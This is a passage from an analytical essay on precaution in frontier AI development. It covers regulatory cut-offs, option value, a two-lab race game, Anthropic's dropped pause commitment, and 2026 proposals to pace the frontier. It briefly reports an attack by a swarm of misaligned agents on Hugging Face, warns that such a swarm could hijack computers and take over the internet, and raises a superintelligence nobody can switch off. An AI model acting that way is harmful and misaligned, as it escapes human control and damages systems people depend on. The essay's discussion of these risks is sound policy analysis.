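It also depends on how well the test separates the two kinds of system. If d is the distance between their average scores, measured in standard deviations, and scores follow the usual bell curve, then

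cut-off = ln(R)/d + d/2

with the average score of a harmless system set at zero.

Suppose d is 1. If R is 1, the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. If R is 1/10, the cut-off is so low that the regulator stops about 96 per cent of harmless systems and allows only those with very low scores. If R is 1/100, practically every system scores above the cut-off. The regulator should then stop the system without waiting for the test, because no likely result would change the decision. For the same reason, it should allow the system at once if R is very high. For values of R in between, the regulator should wait and monitor, since the evidence can still change the decision.

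The invented model falls in the middle zone. Wrongly allowing it would lead to a million deaths, compared with 2,000 for wrongly blocking it, but it is 999 times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so R is about 2. The decision should therefore depend on the result of a reasonably good test.

A poor test makes the middle zone smaller. If d is only 0.5, an R of 1 to 10 is already enough to stop practically everything. With a useless test, any difference between the two expected costs settles the decision. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why people take extreme positions on AI. Those who don't trust the science have no reason to wait for it, so they go by their own view of the costs. Some demand a halt, while others want no restrictions.

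In Kaivanto's model, a regulator is too cautious if it blocks a system when R is high, or if it keeps ordering studies when no plausible result would change its decision. Kaivanto also counts any danger that the precaution creates as a harm of blocking. Sunstein treated such dangers as a contradiction in the precautionary principle, but here they only make an immediate stop harder to justify.

Regulators can keep a product in the middle zone by letting a company try it on a small scale, for a limited time and under supervision. This is called a regulatory sandbox, and financial regulators already use it widely. A mistake does less harm because few people are exposed, and the regulator learns things it couldn't learn by keeping the product off the market. Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses and so estimate how much harm a mistake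 would do. A sandbox for one medical use of a model is much more feasible than one for the model itself.

### Irreversible harm and the chance to learn

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why a chance to learn can justify waiting even when the expected benefits of going ahead exceed the expected harms. They considered whether to develop a wilderness. If people wait, they can still develop it after learning that it has little value, but they can't undo the damage if they develop it and then learn that it was precious. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value.

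Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is similarly hard to reverse. Suppose publication would bring benefits worth 100 if the model is safe and harm worth 300 if it isn't, and there is a 20 per cent chance it isn't. Waiting a year would lose a tenth of the benefits but reveal whether the model is safe.

- Publish now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20
- Wait, then publish only if it is safe: 0.8 × 90 = 72
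- Wait but learn nothing, then publish anyway: 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12

Publishing now passes a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting is much better if people learn something in the meantime and worse if they don't. If the developer instead runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after only a tenth of the harm, releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting. A delay that is sensible before an irreversible release can therefore be excessive when the developer can withdraw the model.

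Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked in 2000 whether greater scientific uncertainty should always make people more careful about harm that builds up over time, such as pollution. People who expect to know more later have a reason to keep their options open, but they can also expect to handle the problem better once they understand it, which makes restraint today less urgent. According to Kaivanto, greater uncertainty is guaranteed to justify more restraint only under certain conditions. One condition concerns the curvature of utility. For the kind of curve Jones uses, this condition holds only if γ is 1 or less, which is below the values Jones finds most credible. Greater uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to show that people should hold back.

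The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have applied this kind of reasoning to technologies like AI. In their model, society gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous, and should adopt it slowly at first, then faster as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe. They find that if the possible damage grows along with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would destroy more.

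All of this assumes that warnings arrive in time. If the first clear sign that a superintelligence is dangerous is that nobody can switch it off, people who adopt it gradually will learn of the danger too late. Testing the system before deployment may be the only useful way to learn. If so, the length of the delay should depend on how quickly the tests produce information.

### Evidence of too much caution

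Drug regulation offers some of the best evidence that caution can go too far. American regulators usually demand enough evidence that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of approval. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, based on how much death and disability each disease causes. They calculated that regulators should accept a chance of about 25 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only a little over 1 per cent for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

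If the estimates of harm are right, the same standard of evidence for approving drugs is far too strict for one disease and somewhat too lax for another. A dying patient has much more to lose from a delay than from an ineffective drug. AI developers can apply the same idea by demanding less evidence for a use with large benefits and limited dangers. But the calculation for drugs relies on clinical trials and death statistics, and a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. A dangerous frontier model could harm people who never use it, and nobody has comparable statistics on how many.

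The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that people who feared big changes have often blocked them in some large region for a time, and that this has on average gone badly for those regions. He would therefore want concrete reasons to think that AI is unusually dangerous before he supported blocking it. He knows of no committee that held back a major change until it looked safe and then allowed it. In his view, such committees have typically blocked changes indefinitely. He also thinks a pause in AI would teach people little, because they learn about AI mostly by using it.

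Hanson's claim is hard to check without a list of the changes that people blocked and what happened next. There are clear exceptions, such as thalidomide, which American regulators refused to approve around 1960 and which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. But his claim is only about the average, so a few exceptions don't refute it.

A more serious objection is that no track record can include human extinction. People can compare a region that blocked a change with one that allowed it only because both survived. Even without this problem, a short record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If each of 20 major changes had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about an 82 per cent chance of surviving them all. Hanson's record is therefore much better evidence about what people lose by blocking ordinary technologies, including most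 current uses of AI, than about the risk from superintelligence.

### The price of precaution

In *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe tries to determine how much a society should be willing to give up for safety. The price consists of the benefits and opportunities that people lose, the money that could have reduced better understood dangers, and any new risks that the precaution creates. Ignoring a danger is reckless, but accepting an implausibly high price to avoid it is also a moral mistake.

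Munthe describes two ways to decide how much to sacrifice for precaution. Risk neutrality gives the same answer as a risk-benefit criterion. The other approach gives harm extra weight and accepts a greater sacrifice to avoid it. He favours this approach and treats risk neutrality as the least caution that is ever responsible. He also rejects any amount of caution that would systematically paralyse decisions.

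In the example, the extra weight determines how long to wait. Suppose that each death in the catastrophe counts w times as much as a life the model saves, and that the developer's analysis is sound:

- release now: 2,000 − 1,000w
- release after six months: 1,500 − 400w
- release after twelve months: 1,000 − 200w

With w at 1, waiting six months is best, as before. Waiting twelve months is best when w is between 2.5 and 5, and when w is above 5, withholding the model is better than releasing it on any of the three dates. A developer who wants to wait the full year can therefore defend the delay only by arguing that a death in the catastrophe is more than two and a half times as bad as a death from disease.

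Munthe doesn't supply a value for w. He proposes instead that once some option gives everyone affected an acceptable mix of risks and chances, the risks of the other options become harder to justify. This would favour caution in a rich and secure society and more risk-taking in a desperate one. The proposal leaves open what counts as acceptable, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether a given delay is too long.

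People may also prefer the present course just because they are used to it. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this in 2006. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is whether they think changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If they do, they should explain why the present value is the best one, or else suspect a bias towards the status quo.

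For example, someone may oppose both delaying a new AI model by six months and releasing it six months sooner. The planned date probably depends on investors, the supply of chips and rivals' plans, so it would be a coincidence if it were also the best date for humanity. Supporters of a pause face the same test. If they think ten years is right, they should be able to explain why nine would be too short and eleven too long. Either side may have a good answer, since a change in either direction can make things worse when a plan is already close to the best one. Changing a plan may also cause problems in itself. The test can reveal unexamined assumptions, but it doesn't show which direction is better.

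### When should a pause end?

A pause is less likely to last too long if its supporters say in advance what would end it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. PauseAI wants development to resume once there is a good enough consensus that people know how to build aligned AI of any power, and systems are in place to do so carefully and democratically. Elsewhere in the same document, PauseAI sets a higher standard, asking for AI that is "provably safe".

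These standards could lead to very different waits. In the stopping rule's first example, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at 20 per cent a year. If "provably safe" means a risk of one in a million, reaching that level would take about 61 years. With a background hazard of 1 per cent, the chance of surviving the wait and launching successfully would be about 54 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for launching at once. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, it would be 94 per cent, only a few points below the best possible result. A demand for near-certainty is therefore disastrous for people alive today, but does little harm if all that matters is humanity's survival and the background hazard is low.

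PauseAI acknowledges the danger of pausing for too long, including that AI could become taboo and people might never get its benefits. To reduce that danger, it proposes stating the conditions of the pause clearly and restricting only the largest general models. It would also allow some training runs if developers can assure that the runs are safe, so that researchers could keep learning. But its proposal covers any general model that developers expect to surpass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. All of today's leading models have passed that level, so the restriction is now much broader than when GPT-4 was the best model available.

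In arguing that the danger is already large enough to justify a pause, PauseAI also writes that the risks have to be balanced against the costs of pausing. But its conditions for ending a pause don't mention costs. A government could correct this by setting a date on which the pause ends unless officials renew it. At each renewal, they would have to estimate how much another year would lower the risk and what people would lose by waiting.

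The choice between these two kinds of condition matters most if safety research stalls. Under PauseAI's conditions the pause would continue, but under regular review the lack of progress would count against renewing it. Officials could still keep the pause if the remaining risk were intolerable, but they could no longer justify it by the safety work it was supposed to allow.

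## Caution when rivals do not stop

The stopping rule assumed that nobody else launches first. But several companies build frontier AI, and if one holds back, another may simply launch instead. So a risk limit that would be right if every developer followed it can be wrong for one developer acting alone.

### A game with two developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each decide whether to wait for better safeguards or go ahead. The invented numbers give each outcome's monthly value, first to A and then to B.

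| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A goes ahead** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would rather wait together than race. But whatever B does, A gains 2 by going ahead, because it gets 8 instead of 6 if B waits and 2 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both go ahead and each get 2.

Penalties can make waiting stable. If inspectors catch a violator with probability q and fine it an amount f, the expected fine for going ahead is q × f, and waiting is better once that exceeds 2. If inspectors catch only half of violators, the fine must exceed 4.

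Verification can help even without fines, because a developer that sees its rival break the pause can do the same. Suppose noticing takes three months. The cheat gains 2 a month until then, 6 in total, but afterwards loses 4 for every month that both would otherwise have kept waiting. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the pause had less than a month and a half left when the other developer noticed. This makes a pause with an expiry date weakest near its end, although the chance of renewal reduces the problem. The calculation also assumes that the cheat's advantage ends when the other developer follows. If AI that automates research could turn a three-month lead into a permanent one, the other developer would notice too late to catch up.

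A clear lead changes the payoffs for the developer that has it. If A is two years ahead, B can't overtake it during a six-month wait, so waiting alone might be worth 5 to A instead of 0. Going ahead while B waits might be worth 5 instead of 8, because A would gain little from a longer lead and would still be exposed to danger. A then does best to wait whatever B does. But B still has a strong incentive to go ahead, which shrinks A's lead and weakens A's reason to wait.

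Even developers without a lead may value going ahead alone at only 5 if they fear their own systems. Waiting together, worth 6, is then the best outcome for both, and neither has a reason to go ahead if it trusts the other to wait. If p is the chance that B waits, waiting is worth 6p to A and going ahead is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), so A should wait if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. In this version, reliable information that the rival will wait is enough to make waiting the better choice. OpenAI complained in November that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It decided to publish its models' perplexity over time as a step towards a shared measure.

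Outsiders can't easily tell which version of the game the companies are playing. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models while they called for a slower pace. The releases don't prove that the calls were insincere, because in both versions a developer goes ahead if it expects its rival to. But a company that would like to race ahead alone could also call for a slower pace, since it benefits if its rivals wait.

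### Marginal risk

A developer that expects its rivals to go ahead can argue that its own release changes little. Sometimes this is true, and withholding the model would then be too cautious by a risk-benefit criterion, because it would give up the benefits and protect hardly anyone.

The argument that a rival will release anyway fails when every developer relies on it. Suppose two developers each have a finished model that would create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if released alone. The second release would add almost no risk, because an attacker needs only one model. Each developer assumes that the other will release, concludes that its own release adds almost no risk, and goes ahead. Together they raise the risk from zero to 1 per cent, although each counted its own contribution as almost nothing.

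A limit on marginal risk also allows the gradual build-up that Vredenburgh describes, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each release may add up to 1 in 1,000 to the risk, ten releases that each add 0.9 in 1,000 raise the total by about 9 in 1,000 without breaking the limit. Measuring from a fixed date or capping the total would prevent this, but careless rivals might then use up the allowance and leave none for a careful developer.

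French railway engineers have a rule that looks similar, called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. The rule works well when the new system replaces an old one with a known accident record. If ten people a year died on the old line and no more than ten die on the new one, the total hasn't risen, and any improvement raises the standard for the next line.

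A new AI model often comes into use alongside its rivals instead of replacing them, so a model just as safe as the existing one could nearly double the total risk. It might add much less if users switched from the existing model. The existing model also has no long safety record, unlike the old railway line. If developers could choose any available model for comparison, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

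### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". According to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

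The second version made it much easier for Anthropic to relax its commitments. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would also press the American government to regulate.

When Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, it kept its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. As GovAI explains, the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Waiting was worthwhile in the game under much the same conditions.

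The company's main reason also follows the game. If it stopped alone, it would fall behind, less responsible developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. This gave it a weak case for asking others to act.
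- American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

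The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the change a broken promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account. Mowshowitz points out that the old clause let Anthropic follow a careless rival past a threshold, while the new policy lets it go first, even if the added risk isn't small. He fears that "you should see one of the other guys" will become an excuse for almost any release.

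GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, first reacted negatively but became more positive on closer study. They think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have alerted the public in a way that a Risk Report can't. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the commitment and used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. So they prefer that it dropped the commitment openly and published more about its risks. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

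This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but later events weaken the claim that a company can't stop alone and stay competitive. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September at what it calls "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Both remained among the leading developers. Companies seem able to stay competitive through short pauses, but these cases are little evidence of whether one could survive a pause that lasted years.

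Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but makes its minimum safeguards depend on how careless the other developer is. The judgement about overall risk is also a judgement about marginal risk, so two companies could each honestly conclude that adjusting in response to the other adds little.

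### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers can take more risk than a single developer would, even if they aren't competing. Suppose they all want only what is best for humanity, and any one of them can publish the weights of a certain kind of model. Their estimates of the danger differ, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

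Suppose publication would cause 1,000 more deaths than it prevented. Each developer's estimate of the net effect contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 deaths. A single developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly expecting a net gain. If five developers judge independently, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one makes this mistake.

Each developer should therefore publish only if its estimate favours publication by some margin. To bring the chance of a mistaken publication back down to 16 per cent, each of the five would have to publish only if it expected a net gain of more than about 825 lives. This extra caution would rarely prevent a beneficial publication. If publishing would really save 1,000 lives on balance, the chance that at least one of the five would still publish is over 98 per cent.

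The rule works only if the most optimistic developer follows it too. It is less necessary if the developers rely on the same tests and research, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. Pooling their estimates before anyone acts is a better solution, if they can agree to it. The average of five independent estimates would wrongly favour the harmful publication only about 1 per cent of the time.

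The problem is reversed when any one of several people can block a release. Suppose five regulators each have a veto over a model that would save 1,000 lives on balance, and their estimates contain the same kind of error. The chance that at least one blocks it is then 58 per cent. Giving many bodies a veto can therefore produce excessive caution even if each judges fairly.

### Proposals for a common pace

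In the summer of 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and stresses that the signatories are asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Some signatories want more. Axios quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compares a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says that developers must coordinate to slow down.

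Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents can do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps:

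1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which provides the verification that the game requires but no penalties. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling advanced AI. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

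In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls for a law, though he still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. Regulators could extend the wait. Unlike a voluntary agreement, such a law would apply to a developer that preferred to race.

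*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to get AI developers to pause when a model shows dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, or hire a single auditor whose findings about one company's model would lead them all to pause. A government could also require them by law to test their models and pause if the tests reveal dangerous abilities.

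OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Google and Anthropic to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the model is FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies had first sought federal oversight. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected publicly, according to reporting summarised by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

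The planned body would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. Its founders hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself. They expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models. In the game's terms, some players could keep going while the members waited.

### Objections to coordination

Competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), he writes that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The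 payoff table gives some reason for suspicion because it includes only what the developers value. They might gain from waiting together while the public lost a useful product. If a government set the pace by law, the companies would not have to agree on it.

A law could favour the leading companies too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Amodei's proposals cover only developers at or near the frontier, which partly answers this objection. His company would still gain if the rules kept new rivals away from the frontier. That conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

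The objection about China is harder to answer. President Trump rejected the September proposals, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He would withhold advanced chips from China, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones without permission, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China's foreign ministry rejected attempts to curb its technology, and the state-backed *Global Times* saw a "Cold War" mentality.

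A lead makes it safer for American developers to wait, as in the game. But the measures that protect the lead may also make China less willing to cooperate, and a rival that expects to stay behind has more reason to race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from or steal would be less advanced. This is plausible for companies that depend on American models, but the argument is weaker the more China can develop on its own.

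Other critics think pacing is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he and supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether China would comply. If he wouldn't, they disagree about whether developers can build superintelligence safely and whether its benefits justify the attempt.

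### What had changed by December 2026

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a joint text in Paris on November 9, promising to report known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

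Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies aren't giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch their standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They don't appear to have launched it by early December.

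The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance. If the auditors publish enough for rivals to trust their findings, each company will have better reason to believe that the others are being careful. But the accord still has no penalty for a company that would rather race.
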